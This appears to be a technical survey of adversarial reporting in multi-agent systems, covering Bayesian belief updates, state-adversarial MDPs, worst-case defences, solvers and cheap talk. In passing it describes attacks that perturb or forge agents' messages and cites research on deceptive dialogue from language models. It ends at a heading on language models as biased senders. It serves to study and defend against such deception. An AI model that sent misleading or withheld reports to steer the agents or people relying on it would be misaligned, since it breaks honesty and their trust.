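# Adversarial reporting in multi-agent communication: how senders mislead receiving agents, and the defences

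## Reports, beliefs and the ways a sender can mislead

Adversarial reporting is the use of messages to make another agent act badly. It arises in multi-agent systems, where several decision-makers (robots, vehicles, programs, sometimes people) act in one environment and each sees only part of it. The sender is the agent that sends a message, and the receiver is the agent that reads it and acts. A report is a message that conveys, truly or falsely, what the sender has observed or how the world is. "Message" is a broader term that also covers the strings of numbers that trained agents learn to send each other, which have no fixed meaning. A report is adversarial when the sender chooses it because it moves the receiver towards an action that is worse for the receiver or its team.

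Agents run this risk because they gain a lot from communicating. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, describe two robots on a grid that must meet as soon as possible. Each knows its own coordinates but cannot see the other, and a move sometimes fails. From a single message, the receiver can learn the sender's position, which it could not sense itself. They show that, for teams like this one, sharing local observations is enough to achieve the best possible decentralised control. But the two robots share one goal, so neither has any reason to misreport its position.

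### The model in words and in symbols

The state is the whole situation at one moment, here the positions of both robots. An observation is the part of the state that one agent senses. An agent's history is everything it has observed and done so far. Its action policy is the rule that maps this history and the messages it has received to an action, and its message policy maps the same inputs to a message for the other agents. A reward is a number that scores the outcome. A team may share one reward, or each agent may have its own.

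Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs*, write a team of two as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process with communication, or Dec-POMDP-Com:

⟨S, A₁, A₂, Σ, C, P, R, Ω₁, Ω₂, O, T⟩

S is the set of states, Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i, Σ is the set of possible messages, and C is the cost of sending one. P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) is the probability that actions a₁ and a₂ turn state s into s′, and R(s, a₁, a₂, s′) is the team's reward for that step. Ωᵢ is the set of agent i's possible observations, O gives their probabilities, and T is the number of steps. Without Σ and C, the model is an ordinary Dec-POMDP, which reduces to a POMDP when there is only one agent.

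Later authors allow random policies. In *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2022), whose notation is lightly simplified here, agent i samples its action from π(aᵢ | τᵢ, mᵢ) and its message from ν(m′ | τᵢ, mᵢ), where τᵢ is its own history and mᵢ the incoming messages. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) also conditions actions on an agent's history and incoming messages.

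Agents in this model report honestly because they all share a single reward function, R. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) instead gives each agent its own reward function, which makes the model a partially observable stochastic game. The message that is best for the sender may then be bad for the receiver. In the extreme case, the sender's reward is −R and the game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses.

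### From a report to a belief

A receiver that cannot see the state acts on its belief, the probabilities it assigns to the possible states given all it has seen and heard. Bayes' rule updates that belief when a report comes in:

new belief in s ∝ P(report | s) × old belief in s

The sign ∝ means that the receiver then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

For a sensor, P(report | s) is its accuracy. *Deceptive Kernel Function on Observations of Discrete POMDP* (Zhang and Zhu, 2020) works through the case of a state with two values. If a sensor is right 85% of the time and the agent starts out considering both values equally likely, a true reading raises its belief in the true value to 0.85 and a false one lowers it to 0.15. If someone tampers with the readings and the agent still assumes the old accuracy, a falsified reading shifts its belief as much as a genuine one. In the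 paper's simulations, this tampering substantially lowered the agent's reward.

To interpret a report from another agent, the receiver needs a model of how that agent talks. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) makes this model explicit by having the listener multiply its old belief by its estimate of the speaker's policy. The paper's "naive" listener assumes that any fact the speaker states is true with probability 1 − ε, for some small ε. A receiver can therefore apply Bayes' rule correctly and still end up badly wrong if its estimate of the sender's policy is wrong.

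### A choice between two routes

Suppose a delivery vehicle must choose between two routes. Route A is worth 10 if it is clear and 0 if it is blocked. Route B is always worth 4. The vehicle believes A is equally likely to be clear or blocked, so A is worth 5 on average and, without further information, the vehicle takes it.

Now a second vehicle, which has seen route A, reports "blocked". The receiver thinks such reports are right nine times in ten:

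P(clear | "blocked") = (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.1

Route A is now worth only 1, so the receiver takes B and leaves A to the sender. If the sender is honest, the receiver does better by trusting its reports. Half the time the report is "clear" and A yields 9, and half the time it is "blocked" and B yields 4, so the receiver averages 6.5, compared with 5 without reports.

But the sender might be a liar that says "blocked" whatever it has seen. Let p be the probability of that. When A is clear, the receiver hears "blocked" with probability p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.9p. When A is blocked the figure is p + 0.9(1 − p), or 0.9 + 0.1p. The two sum to 1 + p, and the even prior cancels out:

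P(clear | "blocked") = (0.1 + 0.9p) / (1 + p)

The receiver should stay on A when ten times this probability exceeds 4. That gives 0.1 + 0.9p > 0.4 + 0.4p, or p > 0.6.

| Chance p that the sender is a liar | Chance that A is clear after "blocked" | Worth of A after "blocked" | Best reply to "blocked" | Average payoff over all reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.0 | B | 6.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.23 | 2.3 | B | 6.0 |
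| 0.4 | 0.33 | 3.3 | B | 5.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 4.0 | either | 5.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.46 | 4.6 | A | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 5.0 | A | 5.0 |

The threshold is surprisingly high. Even at p = 0.55, when the sender is more likely than not a liar, the receiver should still do what the liar wants, because an honest report would be so useful. The threshold also depends on the fallback, and would drop to one third if B's payoff were 3 instead of 4. The report "clear" keeps its full weight at every p below 1, because this liar never sends it. At p = 1 the belief returns to its starting value of 0.5, because a sender whose reports do not depend on the state cannot change the belief of a receiver that knows this.

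The damage comes from a wrong estimate of p. A receiver that assumes p = 0 and meets the liar takes B every time and averages 4, one less than it would with no informant. Whenever A was clear, it gives up 6. Often nobody has a sound estimate of p, which is one reason to use the worst-case formulation, where the receiver plans against the most damaging reports the sender could make.

### Where false reports come from

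The liar in the example need not wish the receiver any harm. A self-interested vehicle that wanted route A to itself would always say "blocked", and self-interested agents can learn such lies in training without anyone teaching them. A hostile sender, which wants the receiver to lose, would instead tell a trusting receiver "blocked" when A is clear and "clear" when A is blocked, and the receiver would average 2. But a receiver that recognises the pattern can reverse every report and average 7, which is better than it does with the honest but fallible informant. A hostile sender facing an alert receiver therefore has to tell the truth some of the time.

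In other cases the sender is sound, but someone else corrupts what arrives. *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to do this over an open wireless link: an attacker can intercept messages and replace them, or hijack a teammate and broadcast forgeries under its real identity. Encryption helps against interception. It does little against hijacking because the attacker alters the message before the agent sends it, as *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) points out.

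An honest fault can mislead a receiver in the same way as a deliberate lie. A sensor stuck on "blocked" sends the same reports as the selfish vehicle, and Bayes' rule gives the same belief for both because it uses only the probability of each report in each state. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease model broken components that send conflicting information as traitorous generals. Sun and colleagues argue that natural errors are no worse than deliberate attacks, so a defence against attacks also covers errors.

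Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, object that the traitor model is poorly suited to systems with many selfish agents. The model needs a limit on how many participants misbehave, and no such limit is plausible where every participant may gain by cheating. They separate "Byzantine" nodes, which may do anything, from "rational" ones, which break the rules only when they benefit. This distinction matters for defence because a penalty can make a rational sender honest but has no effect on a stuck sensor, and a hostile sender may accept the penalty in order to do harm.

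### Lies, silence and small changes

Under the traditional definition, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), someone lies by making a statement they believe to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. By this definition, a stuck sensor does not lie, and neither does a sender that passes on an error in good faith, or one that knows route A has just reopened but truthfully reports that it was blocked an hour ago. Philosophers call this last kind of statement a palter. The definition also rules out lying to a robot, because the speaker must believe the addressee is a person. For work on artificial agents, it makes more sense to look at a statement's effect. Abdulhai and colleagues measure how far the listener's beliefs are from the truth after the speaker has spoken, regardless of the form the statement took.

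Silence can also mislead. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) gives the logician Chiaki Sakama's definition of withholding information, which differs from the definition of lying only in that the agent makes no statement. In the two-route case, a sender that has perfect sight and wants route B to itself could report "clear" when A is clear and say nothing when A is blocked. A receiver that treats silence as no news keeps its belief that A is clear at 0.5, takes A and gets 0. A receiver that knows the sender's habit interprets silence as "blocked", takes B and gets 4.

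People often fail to draw that inference. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple sender-receiver game in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information, at least until they got repeated feedback. Machines on a bad radio link have more reason not to draw the inference, because messages get lost. If "clear" reports go missing with probability q, the chance that A is clear after silence is q/(1 + q), and the receiver should stay on A once q exceeds two thirds. Hu and colleagues design for loss rates from 60% to above 90%, so over much of that range a sender could pass off deliberate silence as message loss. Silence is also hard to punish because, as Aiyer and colleagues note, when one node accuses another of failing to send a message, a third party usually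 cannot tell which of them is at fault.

When the message is a list of numbers, a third method is to change those numbers slightly. In Xue and colleagues' 2022 attack, a compromised agent adds a learned change to its normal message, and training penalises the size of that change. Standen and colleagues cap the distance between the original and altered messages. They treat an attack as easier to detect when its changes are larger, more frequent or spread across more messages, and they distinguish these alterations from attacks that inject new messages.

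A small change to a message does little harm if the message is a sound probability. Shifting a reported 0.42 chance that A is clear to 0.38 makes the receiver switch to B, but the receiver loses only 0.2 on average, because the two routes are worth almost the same near the threshold. Learned messages lack this protection because they feed into a neural network, where a slight change of input can produce a quite different action. A different action is not always a worse one, so Standen and colleagues score "success" (the action changed) separately from "impact" (the team did worse). Sun and colleagues observe that a change can also be large by any numerical measure and still look ordinary, for example when one word in a sentence is swapped for another.

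### Why a false message is harder to notice than odd behaviour

An attack that makes an agent drive in circles is noticeable because the agent's own results suffer and others can see its behaviour. Sun and colleagues contrast this with tampering that changes only messages, where the senders behave as before and the false reports have the same form as true ones. Xue and colleagues' compromised agent keeps its old action policy so that its behaviour does not reveal the attack. Learned messages are even harder for the receiver to check. Hu and colleagues describe them as opaque codes that go straight into the policy, and add that accepting a false one also distorts how the receiver interprets later messages.

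The receiver relied on the report because it could not see for itself, and a false report may also steer it away from the one place where it could have checked. For example, a vehicle that takes route B because of a false report about route A never learns whether A was clear.

When other agents do pass the place a false report describes, the lie tends not to last. The Daily Herald's *Traffic-weary homeowners and Waze are at war, again* (2016) describes Timothy Connor, a Maryland resident who tried to keep commuters off his street by posting false wrecks and speed traps on Waze, a navigation app that pools data from its drivers. He did this every rush hour for two weeks, with little effect, until the app blocked him. Rogers (2014), in *People finding their 'waze' to once-hidden streets*, heard of similar plans in Los Angeles, though nobody interviewed would admit to having carried one out.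 Waze explained that the next ten drivers down the street cancel a false report, so the correction depends on ten drivers taking the street despite the report.

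## The min-max problem between a receiver and a hostile sender

A receiver that cannot estimate how likely the sender is to lie can plan for the worst case. It looks for the policy that gives the highest reward when the sender knows that policy and picks the most damaging reports it can. In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue for planning this way even when the receiver thinks it knows the sender's method, because the sender can lie about its method to trick the receiver into choosing a policy that benefits the sender.

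### The moves of the game

The standard version comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. They call it a state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP. (A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a model in which the next state depends only on the present state and action.) They had bad sensor readings in mind, such as a GPS error that sends a car into a wall, but the mathematics is the same when the false reading is a report from another agent. Each step goes like this:

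1. The world is in a true state s. The sender sees it and the receiver does not.
2. The sender picks a report r from B(s), the set of reports it is able to make when the true state is s.
3. The receiver hears r and draws an action a from its policy π(a | r).
4. The receiver earns R(s, a, s′), and the world moves to s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a).

The report affects the world only through the receiver's action. If ν is the sender's policy and b the probability distribution of the starting state, the receiver's problem is

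max over π of min over ν of E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ], with the first state drawn from b

where Rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The game is zero-sum.

In Zhang and colleagues' setting, B(s) is usually a set of states close to s, such as all positions within the GPS error. B(s) can also account for a receiver's own sensors by containing only reports that agree with s on whatever those sensors detect. A photograph that the sender cannot fake, or a witness it cannot bribe, also removes reports from B(s).

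### The worst case for a fixed receiver

Suppose first that the receiver has settled on a policy π that looks only at the latest report. Write V(s) for what π earns from state s against the worst sender. Zhang and colleagues show that V satisfies

V(s) = min over r in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | r) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

This equation adds a minimum over reports to the front of the usual Bellman equation, which defines a state's value in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. We can solve it by starting with any guess for V and repeatedly replacing it with the value of the right-hand side. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. The method works because the sender faces an ordinary MDP in which its actions are reports and its rewards are the receiver's losses. The sender therefore doesn't need to randomise against a fixed receiver.

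McMahan and colleagues prove that the sender can therefore compute a best attack in time polynomial in the size of the problem, or learn one by trial and error if it does not know π. Finding even a nearly optimal policy for the receiver is NP-hard, including when both players must be memoryless, so there is no fast general method unless P = NP. McMahan and colleagues trace the difficulty to false observations. If the receiver sees the true state and the attacker can tamper only with the receiver's actions, its rewards or the state itself, the receiver can compute its best defence against a hostile attacker in polynomial time.

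Zhang and colleagues give a small example of how badly a sensible policy can do. Three states, S1, S2 and S3, form a ring, and the receiver can either stay or move on to the next one. It earns 1 for moving on from S1 and 1 for staying in S2 or S3. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 100 in total. Given true reports, the best policy moves on from S1 and then stays put, which earns 100 from any starting state. If the sender can make any report in any state, it can report S1 as S2, and both S2 and S3 as S1. The receiver then stays in S1, moves on from S2 and S3, and earns 0. A receiver that chooses at random at every step, with equal probability of staying or moving, earns an expected 50 from any starting state, whatever the sender does.

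They also prove that the loss is at most a constant times the largest change that an allowed false report can make to the receiver's action probabilities. This bound is very loose. At γ = 0.99, with rewards no larger than 1, the constant is 19,802. A receiver in the ring can lose at most 100, so the bound is informative only if false reports shift its action probabilities by less than about half a percentage point. Its main use was to motivate a training penalty on such shifts, an early form of the practical methods that make learned policies more cautious.

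### Why an ordinary POMDP cannot express it

A POMDP also hides the state from the agent and has a well-developed theory, but it assumes a fixed table of observation probabilities, O(o | s). Here no such table exists until the receiver has chosen its policy, so the problem requires a new model.

The hostile sender at the two routes lies to a trusting receiver every time. A POMDP represents this habit as a table, and its solution is to reverse every report. That solution is right for as long as the habit lasts, but a sender that learns of the reversal will start telling the truth, and the reversing receiver then averages 2. Putting the "worst" table into the model does not help, because which table is worst depends on the receiver's policy.

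If the sender's policy is fixed, the older theory is enough. Han, Su and colleagues (2022) prove in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* that their version of the game, which has a team of receivers, then reduces to a Dec-POMDP.

### What reports are worth when lying is easy

The two routes also show how much a receiver can guarantee itself when the sender may say anything. Let x be the chance that the receiver takes route A after hearing "clear", and y the chance that it does so after "blocked". When A is clear, the receiver earns 4 plus 6 times its chance of taking A, so the sender picks whichever report makes that chance smaller. When A is blocked, the receiver earns 4 minus 4 times that chance, and the sender picks the report that makes it larger. Averaged over the two states, the guaranteed payoff is

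4 + 3 min(x, y) − 2 max(x, y)

Any gap between x and y lowers this figure, so the receiver should set them equal. The best choice is then x = y = 1, which means the receiver takes A every time and averages 5, the same as it earned with no informant.

The same holds in every SA-MDP where some report r* belongs to B(s) for every state s, even if the sender is not completely free to lie. The sender can then send r* at every step. The receiver learns nothing from these reports, so under any policy, with or without memory, its actions follow a schedule that does not depend on the state. It cannot do better than the best such schedule. It can guarantee that schedule's value by following it and ignoring all reports, so the highest value it can guarantee is the value of ignoring the sender. Zhang and colleagues restrict B(s) for much the same reason, remarking that without bounds on the sender the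 problem "can become trivial".

Silence is a report of this kind. If a hostile sender is always allowed to stay silent, its reports do not improve the outcome the receiver can guarantee, however severe the penalty for false statements.

The receiver can still benefit from using some reports. If the sender can hide a blockage but cannot invent one, it must say "clear" when A is clear and may say either when A is blocked. The guaranteed payoff is then 4 + 3x − 2 max(x, y), which is still at most 5 and equals 5 for every y when x = 1. With x = 1, the receiver can therefore take route B whenever it hears "blocked" without lowering its guaranteed payoff, and it averages 7 if the sender turns out to be honest. Several policies can share the best guarantee but perform quite differently against a less hostile sender, so a receiver has reason to consider milder senders when choosing among them.

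B(s) can also vary from place to place, so a receiver may do well to go where lying is hard. McMahan and colleagues put a receiver on a 10 × 10 grid with patches of lava and let the attacker tamper with observations only in two unmonitored corner regions. The ordinary shortest-path policy, which scored 3 without interference, passed through one of these regions, where false observations led it into the lava for a score of −100. The defended policy took a path between the two regions and still scored 3.

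### Memory and the starting state

The receivers discussed so far mostly react to the latest report alone. A receiver that remembers earlier reports and its own actions can check the latest report against them. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) studies the game when both sides may use everything they have seen. The receiver's history contains the reports it has received and the actions it has taken, but not its rewards, which it does not observe during play.

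In a simple case, memory can expose a lie. Suppose the sender must report state s₃ truthfully, and s₃ always leads to s₁, but the sender can report s₁ as s₂ and s₂ as s₁. A memoryless receiver that hears "s₂" can't tell which of those two states it is in, but a receiver that remembers hearing "s₃" just before knows it is in s₁.

Their first general result assumes a known starting distribution b. A policy is then robustly optimal, meaning that it has the best worst case, exactly when it is part of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player gains by changing only its own. The proof uses a payoff table whose rows and columns are the two players' complete plans, each of which gives one action for every possible history. For a game of fixed length the table is finite, so von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. If both players may randomise over plans, the highest payoff the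 receiver can guarantee equals the lowest payoff the sender can hold it to. The result extends to endless games as a limit, because discounting makes the distant future negligible. A receiver with a robustly optimal policy therefore loses nothing if the sender learns the policy, provided the receiver's random draws stay private.

Whether b is known matters. In the ring example with every report allowed, a receiver that knows it starts in S1 can move once, then always stay, and earn the full 100 while ignoring every report. From S3, the same plan takes the receiver into S1, where it stays and earns 0. Always staying earns 100 from S2 or S3 and 0 from S1. If all three starts are equally likely, always staying is the best schedule and averages 66.7.

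Zhang and colleagues showed that no memoryless policy in this example is best from every starting state, but left open whether a policy with memory could be. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that none can. Such a policy would have to earn 100 from S3, so it could never move while in S3. It would also have to earn something from S1 when the sender truthfully reports "S1" at every step, so after some number of these reports it would have to move with positive probability. But the sender can send the same reports when the true state is S3. The receiver cannot tell the two cases apart, so it could then move out of S3 and lose reward.

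### A four-state misreporting game

Memory can help the sender more than the receiver. Kaplowitz and colleagues show this with a two-step game. The receiver starts in s₀ and makes a first move, A or B. (A third option, C, carries a penalty of 10 and is never worth taking.) A leads to s₂ or s₃ with equal probability, and B leads to s₁ or s₂ with equal probability. The sender sees the new state and reports on it, within limits. The receiver then chooses among A, B and C for its final payoff.

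| True state | Allowed reports | Payoff of A | Payoff of B | Payoff of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | "s₁" or "s₂" | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| s₂ | "s₂" or "s₃" | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| s₃ | "s₃" or "s₁" | −2 | −2 | 0 |

With honest reports, the receiver averages 1 after either first move. If it ignores the reports and always finishes with B, it gets 2 half the time and −2 the other half, which averages 0.

A memoryless sender reports truthfully with probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃ in the three states, and these cannot depend on the receiver's first move. After a first move of A, the report "s₂" can only come from s₂ and "s₁" can only come from s₃, so only "s₃" leaves the state uncertain. The receiver averages 1 − q₃ if it answers "s₃" with B, and 1.5q₂ − 0.5 if it answers with C. After a first move of B, the report that leaves the state uncertain is "s₂". The receiver then averages q₁ if it answers "s₂" with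 B, and 1 − 1.5q₂ if it answers with A.

The receiver will choose the largest of these four numbers, so the sender has to keep all four small. It can make 1 − q₃ and q₁ zero. The other two, 1.5q₂ − 0.5 and 1 − 1.5q₂, always add up to 0.5, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more. The sender's best choice is q₂ = 0.5, which limits the receiver to 0.25.

The sender's best report in s₂ depends on the first move. After A, it should report s₂ as "s₃", so that s₂ and s₃ look the same. After B, it should report s₂ truthfully and disguise s₁ as "s₂". A sender without memory cannot do both, so it has to compromise. A sender that remembers the first move can report "s₃" every time after A and "s₂" every time after B, because the two states that remain possible after each move share a report, even though no single report is available in all three states. The receiver then learns nothing from the reports,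 and its value falls to 0, which it can guarantee by always finishing with B.

A memoryless receiver cannot guarantee 0.25, which Kaplowitz and colleagues describe as the value when both players are memoryless. Let m be the smaller of the receiver's chances of playing B after "s₂" and after "s₃". The sender can hold the receiver to 3m − 1 in s₂ and to −2m or less in s₁ and s₃, so the receiver can guarantee an average of no more than (m − 1)/2, which is never above 0. The memoryless policy they list for the receiver opens with A and then answers "s₁" with A, "s₂" with B and "s₃" with C. It earns 0.25 against the sender they list, but −1.5 against one that reports s₂ as "s₃" and s₃ as "s₁".

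To secure 0.25 against every memoryless sender, the receiver must remember its own first move. It can toss a coin to choose between two plans. In the first, it opens with A, then finishes with B if it hears "s₂" and with C otherwise. In the second, it opens with B, then finishes with B if it hears "s₃" and with A otherwise. The plans average 1.5q₂ − 0.5 and 1 − 1.5q₂, so together they average 0.25 whatever the sender does. For a receiver with memory, facing a sender that also has memory therefore lowers the average it can secure from 0.25 to 0.

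### Solving the game by squeezing its value

Larger games have to be solved by computer. Kaplowitz and colleagues convert the SA-MDP into a zero-sum one-sided partially observable stochastic game, a type of game that already had a solver (Horák, Bošanský and colleagues, *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, 2020). One player sees everything that has happened, and the other sees only its own actions and a stream of observations. According to *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2019), the informed player is uncertain only about the action its opponent is about to take.

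The one-sided game matches an SA-MDP except that its players move at the same time, while the receiver in an SA-MDP acts after hearing the report. The conversion splits each step into two half-steps. The sender picks a report from B(s) in the first, and the receiver picks its action in the second. In each half-step, the other player has only a dummy move. To keep the payoffs the same, the conversion uses a discount factor of √γ per half-step and divides each reward by √γ. Every policy in one game then corresponds to exactly one policy in the other, with the same payoff.

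The solver approximates V*(b), the value of the game when the receiver's belief is b. It keeps a lower and an upper estimate of V*, starting at the worst and best totals that the rewards allow. It plays forward from the starting belief, at each step following the branch that contributes most to the gap between the estimates. At each belief it visits, it solves a one-step game by linear programming, using the current estimates as the values of future play, and tightens both estimates. It stops when the gap at the starting belief is below a chosen tolerance ε.

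The lower estimate comes with a receiver policy that earns at least that much against any sender, and the upper estimate comes with a sender policy that keeps any receiver from earning more than that. The two policies form an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could gain more than ε by changing only its own policy. The receiver can follow its policy using only its own actions and the reports it has heard, without computing a belief, which would require knowing how the sender lies.

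On randomly generated games with four actions per step, solving times rose steeply with the number of steps:

| Steps | States | Solving time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 | under 0.01 |
| 4 | 743 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 12,263 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 196,583 | 52 |
| 10 | 3.1 million | 2,200 |

Kaplowitz and colleagues say that running time grows by a factor of 20 to 30 for every two extra steps, though the last two increases in the table are by factors of about 35 and 42. If the factor were 40, a twelve-step game would take about a day and a fourteen-step game more than a month. Memory is also a limit, since the ten-step game needed 8.6 gigabytes.

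Games with a lot of repetition take much less computation to solve. The largest realistic test used Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road, with a horizon of twelve decisions. Many histories in Freeway lead to equivalent situations, and after merging them, the solver finished in about two seconds.

Freeway also gave the opposite result to the four-state game, because memory helped the receiver:

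| Players in Freeway | Receiver's value |
|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.857 |
| Both with memory | 0.817 |
| Both memoryless (approximate) | 0.759 |

In Freeway, giving the receiver memory recovered about three fifths of what it lost without memory, which Kaplowitz and colleagues attribute to its ability to detect manipulation. Under the game's default settings, the receiver could play perfectly without looking at the screen, so false observations could not hurt it. They therefore searched for two starting positions with screens similar enough for the adversary to pass one off as the other, and made each equally likely. The result shows that memory can help the receiver, but one game arranged in this way is little evidence of how often it will.

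### Several receivers

When a team acts on reports, each member can hear something different. Suppose two robots must meet at one of two sites, only one of which is open, and each is equally likely to be the open one. They score 10 if they meet at the open site, 2 if they meet at the closed one and 0 if they miss each other. If they trust their reports, they score 2 when both hear a lie and 0 when only one does. If they agree on a site in advance and ignore all reports, they average 6.

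Han and colleagues model this as a state-adversarial Markov game. The receivers share one reward, and each has its own adversary with its own set of allowed reports. They prove that some of these games have no team policy that is best from every state. Some also have no equilibrium that holds from every state, because what is stable in one state can conflict with what is stable in another and the receivers cannot tell which state they are in. As with one receiver, the solution is to fix the distribution of starting states and maximise the expected worst case. They prove that such a policy always exists when the sets of states and actions are finite. Their receivers act only on the latest report, so the result does not show how much a team would gain from memory.

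If the adversaries stick to a fixed one-to-one code, so that each true state always produces its own false report, the receivers can decode the reports and the problem becomes an ordinary Markov game. This exception shows that the harm comes from ambiguity and the sender's freedom to adapt.

### Learning against a sender that responds

All of this assumes that the receiver knows how the environment changes, what reward each action brings, and which reports the sender can make. A receiver that has to learn these things faces a further difficulty, because the sender may change its behaviour in response to what the receiver tries.

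Researchers usually score a learner by its regret, the gap between its reward and the reward the best fixed policy would have received. The ordinary definition assumes that the opponent would have behaved the same way whatever policy the learner used. If a receiver believed a hostile sender for a month, the best policy by this measure would have been to reverse every report, even though an adaptive sender would have stopped lying to a receiver that did so. Policy regret corrects for this by calculating each fixed policy's reward using the opponent's response to that policy.

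Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, proves that a learner can keep policy regret over T episodes to the order of √T, apart from logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can improve on this rate. Halving the average shortfall per episode therefore takes about four times as many episodes. The algorithm models the world and the opponent as optimistically as the data allow, then follows that model's best policy for a stretch of episodes so that the opponent's response can settle. It ends the stretch early if new data contradict the model.

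Three conditions limit how far this guarantee applies to hostile reports. First, the opponent's response may depend only on a bounded number of the learner's recent policies, or on older ones with rapidly fading weight. Low policy regret is impossible against an opponent with unlimited memory. Second, the response must change smoothly as the learner's policy changes. A perfect worst-case sender breaks this condition because, in the two-route example, it switches from one report to the other as soon as x passes y, however small the change in policy. Third, the learner's observations over a few steps must reveal differences in how the world works. If the learner observes only the sender's reports, a sender that can send the same report in every state breaks this condition too. The guarantee therefore covers opponents that adapt gradually and cannot hide everything, which are much weaker than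 the sender in the worst-case Bellman equation.

*Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such conditions matter. Its adversary changes the environment's transition probabilities rather than the reports, and may choose a new set for every episode. It fixes the whole sequence in advance, so it does not respond to what the learner does. The paper proves that regret can still be limited to √T growth, but with a factor that rises exponentially with the length of an episode, and that no algorithm can avoid this factor. With ten states and four actions, each extra step in the episode multiplies the number of episodes needed for the same average regret by 40. Arora's opponent follows one fixed rule for responding, so the learner can accumulate evidence about it across episodes. Past episodes are much less useful to the learner when the transition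 probabilities can change every time.

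## Senders whose interests partly agree with the receiver's

In the worst case, a hostile sender that can send the same report in every state leaves the receiver no better off than if it ignored the sender. Many senders are less hostile. A delivery robot asking a charging station for power, for example, wants roughly what the station wants, plus a little extra for itself. How much such a sender can communicate depends on how far its interests differ from the receiver's and on whether it can commit to a way of reporting before it observes the state.

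### Cheap talk

Economists call communication cheap talk when messages have no direct effect on payoffs, are not binding and cannot be verified. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much information such messages can carry. In the usual textbook case, recast here for the charging station, the robot knows how much charge it needs, a number ω that is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The station receives the robot's message and supplies an amount a. The station loses (a − ω)² and the robot loses (a − ω − b)², so the robot's ideal amount is b more than it needs. In this example, the bias b is 1/20.

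The robot cannot credibly state its exact need. If the station supplied whatever number it heard, the robot would ask for ω + 1/20. A station that expected this would subtract 1/20, and the robot would then add 1/10. No amount of padding is stable, because whatever the station subtracts, the robot gains by adding 1/20 more than that.

Vaguer messages can be stable. Suppose the robot says only which of several intervals contains ω, and the station supplies the midpoint of that interval, which is its best guess. For the robot to answer honestly, it must be indifferent between two neighbouring answers when its need falls exactly on the cut-off t between them. Its ideal amount is then t + b, so t + b must lie halfway between the two midpoints. If the lower interval has length L and the upper one length L′, the midpoints are t − L/2 and t + L′/2, and the point halfway between them is t + (L′ −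 L)/4. Setting this equal to t + b gives

L′ = L + 4b

With b = 1/20, each interval must be 0.2 longer than the one below it. Three intervals fit if L + (L + 0.2) + (L + 0.4) = 1, which gives L = 2/15. The cut-offs are therefore 2/15 and 7/15, and the station supplies 1/15, 3/10 or 11/15. A fourth interval does not fit, because the extra lengths alone would total 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2. There can therefore be at most three distinct messages, which we can call "low", "medium" and "high".

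The robot reports honestly because the messages are coarse. A robot that needs 0.13 would like 0.18, but no message brings that amount. "Medium" would bring 0.30, which is 0.12 more than it would like, and "low" brings 0.067, which is 0.113 less, so it says "low".

There are also two less informative equilibria. One has two messages and a cut-off at 2/5. In the other, known as babbling, the message carries no information and the station always supplies 1/2. The station's average loss is 0.083 with babbling, 0.023 with two messages and 0.016 with three. The robot's average loss is always b² = 0.0025 more than the station's. With exact honesty, the robot's average loss would be only 0.0025, compared with 0.018 in the best equilibrium, so the robot itself is worse off because it cannot promise not to exaggerate.

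In general, N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) < 1. Once b reaches 1/4, only the babbling equilibrium remains. Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria take this interval form for a much wider class of preferences. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem and gave a correct proof.

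### Language models as biased senders

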